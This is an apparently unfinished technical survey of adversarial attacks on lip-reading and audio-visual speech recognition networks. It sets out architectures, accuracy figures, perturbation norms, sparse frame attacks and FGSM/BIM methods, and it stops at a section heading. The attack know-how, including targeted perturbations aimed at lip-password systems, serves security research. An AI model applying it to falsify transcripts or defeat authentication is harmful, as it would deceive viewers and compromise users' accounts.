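# Adversarial attacks on lip-reading and audio-visual speech recognition through changes to video frames

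## How lip-reading models read video, and what it means to attack one

Visual speech recognition, or lip reading, is the recognition of words from silent video of a speaker's face. Audio-visual speech recognition uses both sound and video. Neural networks now do both tasks. As with other neural networks, someone who knows how the network computes its output can calculate a small change to the input, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the output wrong. In an attack on a lip-reading model, the perturbation slightly brightens some pixels in the video frames and darkens others, so that the model outputs a word or sentence the speaker never said.

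Most research on these attacks concerns still images. With video, the attacker has dozens of frames to alter and must decide how to divide the change among them. The network also combines information across frames, so a change in one frame can alter what it computes at others. Both complications depend on how the lip-reading model processes a clip.

### From a clip to a word or a sentence

To identify a word from video without sound, a lip-reading system first uses a face detector to find the face in each frame. A second program then locates several dozen landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the lips. The word classifier in *Combining Residual Networks with LSTMs for Lipreading* (2017) uses 66 landmarks. Its software takes the median position of each landmark over the clip, cuts the same region from every frame, resizes it to 112 by 112 pixels and discards the colour. *LipNet* (Assael,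 Shillingford and colleagues, 2016) instead aligns each frame separately so that the mouth stays in one place, then cuts out a colour rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels. Both methods produce a crop of the mouth, and most lip-reading networks receive only this crop.

The crops then pass through a convolutional layer, a bank of small filters that slide over the input. A filter for still images covers a patch of pixels, and a lip reader's filter covers that patch across several consecutive frames (7 by 7 pixels by 5 frames in the word classifier), so it can detect movement, such as lips parting, as well as shape. Filtering across frames improves accuracy. An early version of the word classifier got 69.6% of words right with single-frame filters and 74.6% with five-frame filters, and Assael and colleagues saw word errors rise from 6.6% to about 11% when they removed the time dimension from their own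 model's convolutions. In the word classifier, a residual network, which is a deep stack of ordinary image convolutions, then reduces each time step to a single list of numbers.

Up to this point no number in the word classifier depends on more than a fifth of a second of video. The sequence model removes that limit, and designers have used three main types:

- A bidirectional recurrent network goes through the clip forwards and backwards, carrying a running summary from one time step to the next. The long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) are the usual varieties.
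- A temporal convolutional network slides filters along the time axis. Each extra layer widens the stretch of video that an output depends on.
- A transformer uses self-attention, in which every time step draws directly on every other. *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018) brought this design to large-scale lip reading, and many recent systems use the Conformer, which mixes self-attention with temporal convolution.

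In the word classifier, replacing temporal convolution with a two-layer bidirectional LSTM raised accuracy from 74.6% to 79.6%. Training the whole network together and slightly changing how it combines the LSTM's two directions raised accuracy to 83.0%.

The model's output depends on the task. The word classifier works on the Lip Reading in the Wild (LRW) dataset, which was introduced in the 2016 paper of the same name and covers 500 English words spoken in television broadcasts. The target word appears mid-speech, as in "the election victory", and the network has to ignore the neighbouring words without knowing where the target begins. Each clip is 29 frames, or 1.16 seconds, long according to Ma, Petridis and Pantic's *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019), though the 2017 paper gives 31 frames. At every time step the classifier assigns a probability to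 each of the 500 words, and training sums the losses from all steps. Scoring every step gave about three percentage points more accuracy than scoring only the last.

LipNet produces text, and Assael and colleagues trained it on GRID, a corpus in which 34 speakers each recorded 1,000 sentences. The sentences follow a fixed grammar: command, colour, preposition, letter, digit, adverb, as in "set blue by A four please". The grammar has 51 words and allows 64,000 sentences. Each video has 75 frames (three seconds at 25 frames per second). LipNet passes them through three layers of spatiotemporal convolution and a bidirectional LSTM, and at each time step it gives a probability to every character and to a "blank" symbol. Training doesn't require labels showing which frames belong to which letter, because the loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), sums over every alignment that yields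 the right text.

LipNet had a word error rate of 6.6% on four speakers absent from its training data. This rate is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Three hearing-impaired lip readers averaged 47.7% on the same task, after learning the grammar and watching ten minutes of examples. *NAVIR* (2026) cites error rates of 11.4% on unfamiliar speakers and 4.8% on familiar ones for a later version of LipNet that uses GRUs. The lowest error rate on GRID in the same comparison is 2.3%.

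### Words that look the same

Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Visemes are the mouth shapes that go with those sounds, and there are fewer visemes than phonemes. In the standard example, given in *Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026), the lips close for "p", "b" and "m", so "pat", "bat" and "mat" are hard to tell apart by eye. The differences between these sounds are made in the throat and nose. A common scheme groups the sounds of English into 21 mouth shapes plus silence, with "d", "t", "n" and the "th" of "think" in one group.

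Researchers at the University of Kansas mapped about 20,000 English words by how they look on a speaker's face. *Study reveals what people really see when they read lips* (Lynch, 2026) reports that about a third of English words look like at least one other. For example, "vet", "fit" and "fuzz" look alike even though they sound quite different.

The LRW classifier's mistakes follow this pattern fairly closely. It mistook "spend" for "spent" in 26% of the test clips of "spend" and "benefit" for "benefits" in 18%, but never missed "economic", "Westminster" or "sunshine". An attacker would probably need less effort to turn "spend" into "spent" than to turn "sunshine" into "inquiry", although this is only an inference from errors on ordinary video.

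### How accurate lip readers are in 2026

GRID's vocabulary of 51 words is too small to represent ordinary speech, so current research relies on two larger datasets of natural sentences. *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* introduced LRS2, which comes from BBC television. *LRS3-TED* (2018) introduced LRS3, which contains more than 400 hours of TED and TEDx talks and has a vocabulary of about 51,000 words in its largest portion.

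*Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) reports word error rates of 11.7% on LRS2 and 13.2% on LRS3 for FLARE, a system that takes in the whole face as well as the lips. The best LRS3 figure in its comparison is 12.8%, from a system that needed about 100,000 hours of training video against FLARE's 4,966. Auto-AVSR, an openly available system that many researchers use as a reference point, scores 14.6% and 19.1% on the same datasets, according to a table in *Head-Pose-Aware Visual Speech Recognition with FiLM Modulation* (Teng, Zhang and Saitoh, 2026). Recognizing speech from audio is still far easier than from video. The single model in *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* (2025) has an LRS3 word error rate of 20.9% from video and 0.84% from audio.

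Much of the recent work has gone into the last stage, where a large language model now often writes out the text. There are several ways to connect one:

- FLARE's best version passes visual features through a small adaptor into the language model.
- VALLR, which Teng and colleagues list at 20.8% on LRS2 and 18.7% on LRS3, first predicts phonemes and leaves the language model to assemble a sentence.
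- Razlighi and colleagues let a lip reader propose ten transcripts, and a language model picks one and edits it to fit the surrounding speech.

Researchers disagree about how much language-model decoders help. *From Hype to Insight* (2025) compared systems with similar training data, found that their LRS3 error rates clustered between 24% and 28%, and judged the gains from these decoders modest. Newer results are better. *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) attached a different kind of language model to an existing visual encoder and cut the error rate from 25.8% to 19.4% with 433 hours of labelled video. In FLARE, the language model cut the larger version's error rate from 15.9% to 13.2%.

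These scores come from professionally filmed people who mostly face the camera, and they don't predict performance well on other footage. Jain and Harte (2026), in *AVSRBench*, tested three published systems on GRID, whose grammar was absent from their training data. From video alone, Auto-AVSR had a word error rate of 66.5%. Llama-AVSR, which has a language-model decoder, reached 116%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. The third system, AV-HuBERT, transcribed "Lay white in C 1 again" as "please wine i'll see what". Adding video to clean audio raised Auto-AVSR's error rate from 12.6% to 21.5%, so even unaltered video can make an audio-visual transcript worse when the audio is fine. An attack study therefore has to report how the model performs on unaltered clips, because otherwise readers can't tell which errors the attack caused.

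### Do the models read lips the way people do?

*The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, June 2026) compared three kinds of lip-reading model with people. It used 2,189 silent clips of single English words, with answers collected from 410 participants in earlier research. The strongest model, a large Auto-AVSR, had a lower word error rate than the people (65% against 83%), but it did well on different words. Across the models, errors correlated more strongly with how often a word appears in the LRS3 training text (an average rank correlation of 0.35) than with how hard people found the word to lip-read (0.22).

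Jain and Harte also built a predictor that used no video. It identified 41% of words correctly from their first three phonemes, compared with 35% for the best lip-reading model and 17% for people. They conclude that the models depend mainly on language patterns learned in training and much less on visible mouth movements. The system with a language-model decoder fits that description best. For the single word "gondola", it output "you are not alone".

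The direction of the finding is convincing, but its strength is less so. The text-only predictor received the correct phonemes, whereas no lip reader can tell "p" from "b" by sight. Correlations of this size also leave most of the variation in the errors unexplained. The large Auto-AVSR's answers matched 82% of the mouth shapes in the words, against 53% for people, which would be hard to achieve on isolated words without relying substantially on the video. Jain and Harte consider whether the models detect movements too subtle for people, but prefer the linguistic explanation because of the frequency correlation.

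They did not attack the models, but if they are right, a perturbation that weakens the visual evidence would probably push the output towards a common word or plausible phrase instead of gibberish. Someone reading the captions would then have less reason to be suspicious.

### The attacker's problem

A clip x is a block of numbers with T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide. A grey LRW clip at 112 by 112 pixels contains 29 × 112 × 112 = 363,776 numbers. A LipNet clip, with 75 frames and three colour values per pixel, contains 1,125,000. The attacker adds a perturbation δ of the same shape, so the network f receives x + δ instead of x.

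An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output. Training a network means making a quantity called the loss, J, small for the correct answer y, and the attacker does the reverse:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{T\times H\times W}} \; J\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

A targeted attack seeks an output z that the attacker has chosen in advance, so the loss for that output has to become small:

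$$\min_{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^{T\times H\times W}} \; J\big(f(x+\delta),\,z\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

In both cases the altered pixels must also remain valid brightness values, usually between 0 and 255. The budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attack may use. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the perturbation's size, and the choice of norm affects whether the attacker does better by altering every frame a little or a few frames a lot.

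Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. On GRID, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gets any one of the six words in a sentence wrong, while a fully targeted attack has to make it output one particular sentence out of 64,000.

Ma and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. During training, gradients show how each parameter affects the loss. The attacker computes gradients for the pixels instead, to find whether slightly raising each of the 363,776 pixel values would raise or lower the loss. Changing one pixel by one or two brightness levels has almost no effect, but hundreds of thousands of such changes, all in the right direction, can change the word the model predicts.

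Knowing the model's parameters is a strong assumption. A second assumption, access to the mouth crop, gets less attention. An attacker who can edit only the original video has to make the perturbation survive alignment, cropping and resizing, and changes to the forehead or background are wasted if the software discards those pixels.

### Reasons to attack a lip reader

The most obvious motive for an attack is to falsify a transcript. *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* (2021) lists uses that include captioning speech with damaged audio, transcribing silent films and giving a voice to people who have lost theirs. In each case, the reader or listener has little or no sound to check the output against. Razlighi and colleagues generate new speech in the speaker's own voice, partly from the words that the lip reader proposes, so a false reading could produce audio of the speaker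 saying something they never said.

Silent passwords are another possible target. Hassanat (2014), in *Visual Passwords Using Automatic Lip Reading*, built a login system in which the user mouths a secret word to a camera, with average error rates between about 8% and 21%. *LipLearner* (2023) proposes a "lip password" made of several mouth gestures, for unlocking a phone or approving a payment. Tests of such systems have concentrated on impostors. In *DynamicLip* (2025), people who imitated the user got in 0.37% of the time, a photograph worked 0.68% of the time and deepfake video 1.72%. These attacks all imitate the user, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how well a system would resist a perturbation computed from the model's own gradients. An attacker would need a targeted perturbation, since only one output grants access.

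The attacker may also be the speaker. Someone who posts a silent or muted video might not want software to recover the conversation, and any wrong output would prevent that. Existing work on this idea concerns sound. *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) applies perturbations to internet calls to defeat mass transcription, and *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) applies them to medical voice recordings. The same reasoning applies to lip video, though the need may be smaller. *Sub-word Level Lip Reading With Visual Attention* rates covert lip reading from security cameras as very low risk, because accuracy drops sharply at low resolution, at low frame rates and when the speaker is not facing the camera. That assessment is from 2021, when its system had an LRS3 error rate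 of about 31%, and the best rates have more than halved since. However, Jain and Harte's tests in *AVSRBench* still support the caution about camera angle, since Auto-AVSR got 92.5% of words wrong at a full profile view.

### Two meanings of "spread"

People say that a perturbation "spreads" through a video, and they can mean either of two unrelated things.

Allocation is how the attack divides its changes among the input frames. It depends only on δ, so one can determine it by measuring the size of the change in each frame, without running the network. Propagation is how a change in one frame affects what the model computes at other frames. Measuring it requires running the network on both the clean and altered clips and comparing the internal values at frames whose pixels are identical in both.

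If an attacker changes only frame 10 of an LRW clip, the word classifier's first-layer outputs at frames 8 to 12 can change, because each filter in that layer covers five frames. The bidirectional LSTM then carries information in both directions, so its state at every time step depends on the input at all the others, as Assael and colleagues point out for LipNet. The one altered frame can therefore shift all 29 sets of word probabilities.

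If a network processes each frame separately and averages the results, an attack that slightly changes all 29 frames spreads its changes as widely as possible, but the change to one frame does not affect how the network processes any other.

The architecture determines where a change can have an effect, but the size of that effect ten frames later depends on the trained weights. A recurrent network may well damp it to nothing by then. An attacker who wants to alter few frames needs the effect to persist.

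### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis can establish how a given norm favours concentrating or spreading out the change, but it reveals little about a particular trained network. White-box experiments on lip readers do test trained networks, and they give the attacker full knowledge of the model. They therefore show how small a successful perturbation can be, but not whether an outsider could find it. The most direct evidence on propagation comes from frame-masking experiments, in which researchers perturb only a few frames and count how often the model still fails. Those experiments used action recognition, where the model names an activity such as a sport, and an activity may be recognisable from a single frame in a way that a spoken word is not.

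Researchers measure visibility by formula and by asking viewers, to check whether a small budget produces a video that looks unaltered. Tests with unknown models, shifted clips and compressed video show how well an attack works outside the laboratory. Tests of detection and defence show how well a defender can counter the attacks that the researchers tried, but an attacker who knows about the defence may do better. Few studies attack lip readers directly, so the evidence on several of these questions comes only from other video tasks.

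## How the L-infinity, L2 and L2,1 norms divide change among frames

The norm that limits a perturbation largely determines how much an attacker should change each frame. For a simplified version of the loss, the best perturbation under an L-infinity limit changes every frame by the same amount. Under an L2 limit, it changes frames with larger gradients more, and under an L2,1 limit, it changes only one frame. These results follow from short algebra and apply to any network whose loss has a gradient, including lip readers and action classifiers.

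### Three ways to measure a perturbation

Let δ_t be the part of the perturbation that falls in frame t, and δ_{t,i} the change to pixel value i of that frame. Each frame has n pixel values, so a clip of T frames has d = Tn. The three norms are:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_{t,i}|\delta_{t,i}| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2$$

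The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the clip. The L2,1 norm is the sum, over the T frames, of the L2 norm of each frame's changes.

The L2,1 norm comes from statistics, where researchers often want to drop whole groups of variables from a model. Minimising the number of groups that remain is a hard combinatorial problem. In a video attack each frame is a group, and an attacker who wants to alter 5 frames out of 29 has 118,755 sets of frames to choose from. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) describes the sum of group norms as a substitute for the number of groups that ordinary optimisation methods can handle.

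The set of all perturbations within a given budget is a box under the L-infinity norm and a round ball under the L2 norm. Bach and colleagues draw the L2,1 set for three numbers in two groups, which could be a frame of two pixels and a frame of one pixel. This set looks like two cones joined at their bases. Only the one-pixel frame changes at the two tips, and only the two-pixel frame changes on the circular rim where the cones meet.

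### The best perturbation for a linearised loss

For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly its original value plus a linear term:

$$J\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) \approx J\big(f(x),y\big) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\cdot\delta_t$$

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of frame t. It includes any effect that frame t has on the loss through other frames. An untargeted attacker wants to make the sum as large as the budget ε allows.

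Under an L-infinity limit of ε, each pixel adds the most it can to the sum Σ g_{t,i}δ_{t,i}, which is ε|g_{t,i}|, when it moves by ε in the direction of its gradient. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε sign(g), the step that FGSM takes. Every frame receives a change of the same L2 size, ε√n for n pixel values per frame, whether its gradient is large or tiny. The change is smaller only if some pixels have a gradient of zero or are too close to black or white to move the full distance.

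**L2.** The sum is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient, so δ = εg/‖g‖₂. The "energy" of a perturbation is the sum of its squared changes, and frame t's share of it is

$$\frac{\|\delta_t\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2} = \frac{\|g_t\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

Under the L2 norm, a frame with twice the gradient norm of another gets twice the change and four times the energy. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) derive one formula for the best perturbation under any Lp norm. The L-infinity and L2 solutions are special cases of it.

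**L2,1.** This case takes a chain of inequalities:

$$\sum_t g_t\cdot\delta_t \;\le\; \sum_t \|g_t\|_2\|\delta_t\|_2 \;\le\; \max_t\|g_t\|_2\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\max_t\|g_t\|_2$$

To reach the upper bound, the attacker must put the whole budget into the frame with the largest gradient norm, along that frame's gradient. If several frames tie for the largest norm, any division of the budget among them also reaches the bound. *Greedy Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Exemplar Selection* (Cheng, Askari and colleagues, 2018) uses the same result to pick representative examples from a dataset. Each step of its algorithm puts the whole budget into the one matrix row with the largest gradient.

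The attacker's gain, or the predicted rise in the loss, is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state this for Lp norms in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For L-infinity, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradient values, and the L2 norm is its own dual. For norms that add up over groups, *Gap Safe screening rules for sparsity enforcing penalties* (2016) gives the dual as a maximum over the groups, which agrees with the bound above.

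### Three frames with unequal gradients

Suppose a clip has three frames with gradient norms of 3, 4 and 12. The squares are 9, 16 and 144, which add up to 169, so the whole gradient has an L2 norm of 13. The energy of the best perturbation divides as follows:

| Limit on the perturbation | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| L2 | 5.3% | 9.5% | 85.2% |
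| L2,1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With an L2 budget of 1, the best perturbation raises the loss by 13. If the attacker puts the whole budget into frame 3, the loss rises by 12. Leaving two of the three frames untouched therefore reduces the increase by less than 8%.

Restricting the attack to one frame would lose much more of the gain if the frames mattered equally. Three frames with gradient norms of about 7.5 each also give a total of 13, but changing only one of them raises the loss by just 7.5. In a clip of 29 equally important frames, a one-frame attack gets less than a fifth of the gain. How much a sparse attack loses thus depends on how unevenly the trained network responds to the frames, which the choice of norm does not determine. In an LRW clip, where the target word sits between other words, the middle frames probably have the largest gradients, and an L2 attack would concentrate its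 changes there.

### The same L2 norm in 29 frames or in one

An illustrative clip of 29 grey frames, each 88 by 88 pixels, contains 224,576 pixel values. Changing every one of them by 4 grey levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, gives an L2 norm of

$$4\times\sqrt{224{,}576} \approx 1{,}896$$

A frame has 7,744 pixels, and the square root of 7,744 is 88. If the attacker makes a change with the same L2 norm in only one frame, each pixel can change by 1,896/88, or about 21.5 levels, which is 4 times the square root of 29.

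The two cases have the same L2 norm, so under an L2 limit the attacker has no reason to prefer one over the other except the size of the gradients. Their L2,1 norms differ. Each evenly changed frame has an L2 norm of 4 × 88 = 352, so the L2,1 norm for all 29 frames is 10,208. The one-frame version has an L2,1 norm of 1,896, the same as its L2 norm. The even spread therefore uses about 5.4 times as much of an L2,1 budget, which is again a factor of the square root of 29.

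The difference is starker at equal L2,1 norms. A budget of 10,208 allows a change of 4 levels in every frame or 116 levels in a single frame, which would be an obvious flash. Under an L-infinity limit of 4, changing one frame less does not let the attacker change another one more.

### How budgets grow with the clip

If every pixel in a clip of T frames with n pixels each changes by the same amount c, the L-infinity norm is c regardless of the clip's size. The L2 norm is c√(Tn) and the L2,1 norm is cT√n. Doubling the number of frames multiplies the L2 norm by about 1.4 and the L2,1 norm by 2. Doubling the height and width of the frames doubles both norms.

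A researcher who keeps one L2 budget for clips of different lengths is therefore running different tests. A budget of 1,896 allows 4 levels everywhere in the 29-frame clip and only about 2.5 in a 75-frame clip of the same frame size, although it allows 21.5 levels in a single frame of either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest scaling the budget so that the typical change per pixel stays constant. For an Lp norm this means

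$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

so an L2 budget should grow with the square root of the number of pixel values. They show that this rule also keeps the average ratio of picture to perturbation constant, which makes it a reasonable first guess at constant visibility.

Even with this correction, larger inputs may be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in newly initialised feedforward networks, the gain from a fixed change per pixel grows with the square root of d. They explain this with a single neuron connected to every pixel. Each of its d weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the input grows, but an attacker can make them all contribute in the same direction. In their experiments on images, the effect persisted after training but weakened with stronger regularisation (a training penalty that keeps the gradients small). If the rule also held for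 lip readers, going from 29 frames to 75 would raise the gain by about 60%, but this is a guess because the proof doesn't cover recurrent layers or self-attention.

### Why an L2 figure needs its units

The L2 norm of the same perturbation can vary widely with the pixel scale and with whether it is computed over the whole clip or frame by frame. Changing every pixel in the illustrative clip by one grey level gives a norm of 474 if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 1.86 if they run from 0 to 1. Averaging the norms of the individual frames gives 0.35 on the 0 to 1 scale.

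Ma and colleagues' lip-reading results show this problem. They report L2 norms of 0.87, 1.73 and 3.46 for single-step attacks on LRW in which the largest change to a pixel is 1, 2 and 4. They give the pixel range (0 to 255) but not the crop size or the averaging rule. None of the conventions just listed produces 0.87 for a one-level change to an 88 by 88 crop. For attacks on GRID sentences, they report largest pixel changes between 0.010 and 0.026, which implies a different scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, these are changes of about 2.6 to 6.6 grey levels.

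The figures are still useful for comparisons within each set of results. They double when the largest change doubles, as expected when nearly every pixel changes by the same amount. Comparing them with L2 figures from another study would be a mistake.

The average absolute change also depends on which frames are included. In the one-frame version of the illustrative attack, the average change per pixel is 21.5 levels over the altered frame and 0.74 over the whole clip. The even spread averages 4 levels, so the one-frame change looks more than five times as large when only the altered frame is counted, but less than a fifth as large when the whole clip is.

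### A limit for each frame or for the whole clip

Some attacks treat a video as a stack of images and limit the L2 norm of each frame's perturbation separately, so that ‖δ_t‖₂ ≤ r for every t. The best perturbation then follows each frame's gradient, as in any L2 attack, and changes every frame by the full amount r. This divides the change among frames as evenly as an L-infinity limit does.

For the same three frames, with gradient norms of 3, 4 and 12, a per-frame limit of r = 1 gives the attacker a gain of 3 + 4 + 12 = 19. The matching limit for the whole clip is √3, the combined L2 norm of three frames with a norm of 1 each. This limit raises the gain to √3 × 13, or about 22.5, because the attacker can move change from frames 1 and 2 to frame 3, which ends up with a norm of 1.6, well over the per-frame limit.

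In the 29-frame clip, a per-frame limit of 352 keeps the typical change in each frame at 4 levels or less. The corresponding whole-clip limit of 1,896 would also allow the 21.5-level change to one frame. If a study reports only "an L2 limit" on a video, readers can't tell whether the limit applies to each frame or to the whole clip, and therefore which of these attacks it allowed.

### The sparse attack

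Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, built an attack around the L2,1 norm. Their target was action recognition, and they wanted to find out how few frames an attacker has to alter. In this notation, their untargeted attack on a single clip solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\|m\odot\delta\|_{2,1} \;-\; J\big(f(x+m\odot\delta),\,y\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term penalizes the size of the perturbation, and the second rewards a high loss for the correct label y. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Wei and colleagues also give a targeted version, and can average the loss over many videos to find one perturbation that works on all of them.

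The temporal mask m, which the attacker chooses before the optimisation starts, is one in the frames the attack may alter and zero in the rest. If the mask allows changes to 8 frames of a 40-frame clip, the other 32 (80%) are certain to stay clean. Without a mask (m equal to one everywhere), only the penalty favours leaving frames unchanged.

The L2,1 penalty can remove the change from a frame entirely because reducing the frame's L2 norm by 0.1 always reduces the penalty by 0.1, even when the change is already small. With an L2 penalty on the whole clip, the same reduction lowers the penalty in proportion to the frame's share of the total norm. Shrinking a tiny change therefore barely lowers the penalty, so the frame can keep that change.

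Bach and colleagues give a condition for which frames the attack will alter. When the perturbation is zero, changing frame t is worthwhile only if its gradient norm is greater than λ. In the three-frame example, an attack with λ = 5 would begin with frame 3 alone, and one with λ above 12 would change no frames. But as frame 3 changes, the gradients change too. If further changes to frame 3 become less effective, or if the other frames become more important, the best solution can change several frames.

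That outcome is likely with the loss Wei and colleagues chose, log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. As p falls, this loss rises towards zero and levels off. Once the model is confidently wrong, further changes to the video can barely increase the loss, and the penalty dominates. The more common loss, −log p, keeps rising without limit as p approaches zero.

A penalty also gives the attacker less control than a budget. Bach and colleagues explain that, for convex losses, the two approaches produce the same set of solutions as λ and the budget vary, although no simple rule converts one into the other. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the two sets of solutions may differ. Wei and colleagues tuned λ on training videos, and no value of λ guarantees that every pixel stays within a given limit.

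They compared the L2,1 penalty with a whole-clip L2 penalty, which they described as equivalent to computing a perturbation for each frame separately. For a linearised loss, this equivalence holds only when all frames have the same gradient norm. The comparison tests L2,1 against L2, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary image attacks applied frame by frame.

*FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) later used the same penalty against language models that answer questions about video. Its mask allows changes only to the frames with the most movement, measured by optical flow, which estimates how far each part of the picture shifts between frames. Flow is convenient because it depends only on the video, but a frame with a lot of movement need not have a large gradient. The L2,1 norm does not make the perturbation sparse within each frame, although Li and colleagues say it does. Within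 a frame it is plain L2, which, as Bach and colleagues point out, does not push individual values to zero.

### Why the optimisation cannot start from zero

The natural starting point for an attack is the unaltered clip, with δ = 0. Wei and colleagues found that this made their program produce "NaN", the computer's marker for an undefined number. The cause is the gradient of the penalty. For a frame that has already changed, it is

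$$\nabla_{\delta_t}\|\delta_t\|_2 = \frac{\delta_t}{\|\delta_t\|_2}$$

When the frame has not changed, this is zero divided by zero. The norm has a sharp point at zero, so it has no single slope there. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by starting every value at 0.0001.

Li and colleagues nevertheless list a starting value of zero in their pseudocode, with the same norm. The difference may come from the software. According to *Autograd mechanics*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library PyTorch, when a convex function has no gradient at a point, the library uses the smallest valid slope, which for a norm at zero is zero. For a square root at zero, it may return infinity. A program that calls a built-in norm function can therefore start from zero, while one that squares the values, adds them and takes the root will multiply infinity by zero and get NaN.

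The sharp point matters at the end of the optimisation as well, because it is exactly where a sparse solution should have most of its frames. Wei and colleagues used Adam, a standard gradient method, which tends to leave small values hovering around zero. In their results the change in the last few frames was almost zero. "Proximal" methods deal with this by treating the penalty separately. After each gradient step of size η on the loss, they shrink every frame by a fixed amount:

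$$\delta_t \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{\|\delta_t\|_2}\right)\delta_t$$

The proximal step sets a frame's perturbation to exactly zero if its norm is below ηλ. *PDPGD* (2021) applies a proximal method to attacks on image classifiers, partly because the norm has no gradient at zero. In Wei and colleagues' method, only the mask leaves a frame exactly unchanged.

### Where the linear analysis fails

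Real losses are curved, so the linear formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes. Networks built from piecewise linear units are a partial exception. Roth and colleagues show that such a network's outputs are exactly linear in the input as long as the perturbation doesn't switch any unit on or off. This guarantee does not extend to lip readers with LSTMs, GRUs or self-attention, which contain smoothly curved functions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated in their experiments, which is encouraging, but they tested image classifiers.

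*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) derives the best perturbation under an Lp limit without assuming a linear loss. The resulting equation has the same form as the linear solution, but uses the gradient at the altered clip instead of the original one. Under an L2 limit, a frame's share still follows its squared gradient norm, but the attacker doesn't know that gradient until the attack is complete. This is one reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. An iterative attack such as BIM can leave pixels well inside an L-infinity limit, since a pixel's gradient may change sign between steps.

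The linear formula adds up a separate contribution from each frame, so the predicted effect of changing frame 10 is the same whether or not frame 9 has changed. But in a network that filters five frames at a time and then passes the result through a recurrent layer, changes to neighbouring frames could easily reinforce or cancel each other. Measuring how much they do requires experiments on trained networks.

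The norms are also imperfect measures of visibility. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the search for a norm that matches human perception "a project in its own right". With video, much of the difficulty comes from the order of the frames. Suppose one attacker brightens every pixel of the 29-frame clip by 4 levels, and another brightens the odd frames by 4 levels and darkens the even ones by 4. The two perturbations have the same size under all three norms. At 25 frames per second, the first video is very slightly brighter than the original, while the second flickers 12.5 times a second.

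## Experiments on word recognition

In 2019, Ma and colleagues altered LRW clips so that an audio-visual model would misidentify the spoken word. Theirs is one of the earliest attacks on a lip-reading network, and recognisers have improved considerably since. They used two standard methods from research on still images, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), both of which keep the changes within an L-infinity limit. The model's accuracy was 97.20% on the unaltered clips. FGSM reduced it to between 10% and 38%, and BIM reduced it to almost zero.

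### FGSM and BIM on a clip

FGSM treats the whole clip as one input:

1. The attacker runs the network on the unaltered clip x and computes the loss J for the word the speaker really said.
2. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives one for every pixel in every frame in a single pass.
3. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient.
4. Each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its sign, stopping at 0 or 255 if it would otherwise leave the valid range.

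$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(f(x),y)\big)$$

FGSM changes every frame equally, so if the target word fills 12 of the 29 frames, about 59% of the perturbation's energy goes into the frames of neighbouring words.

BIM takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,255]}\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\,x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

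The process starts from x⁽⁰⁾ = x. The inner clip pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

With a budget of 4, FGSM moves a pixel with a brightness of 100 straight to 104 or 96. BIM with a step of 1 may move it less. If the gradient's sign over six steps is plus, plus, minus, plus, minus, plus, the brightness goes to 101, 102, 101, 102, 101 and 102, so it ends up only half as far from its starting value as the budget allows.

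In a targeted attack, the pixels move in the opposite direction, to lower the loss for the chosen word.

### The attack on LRW

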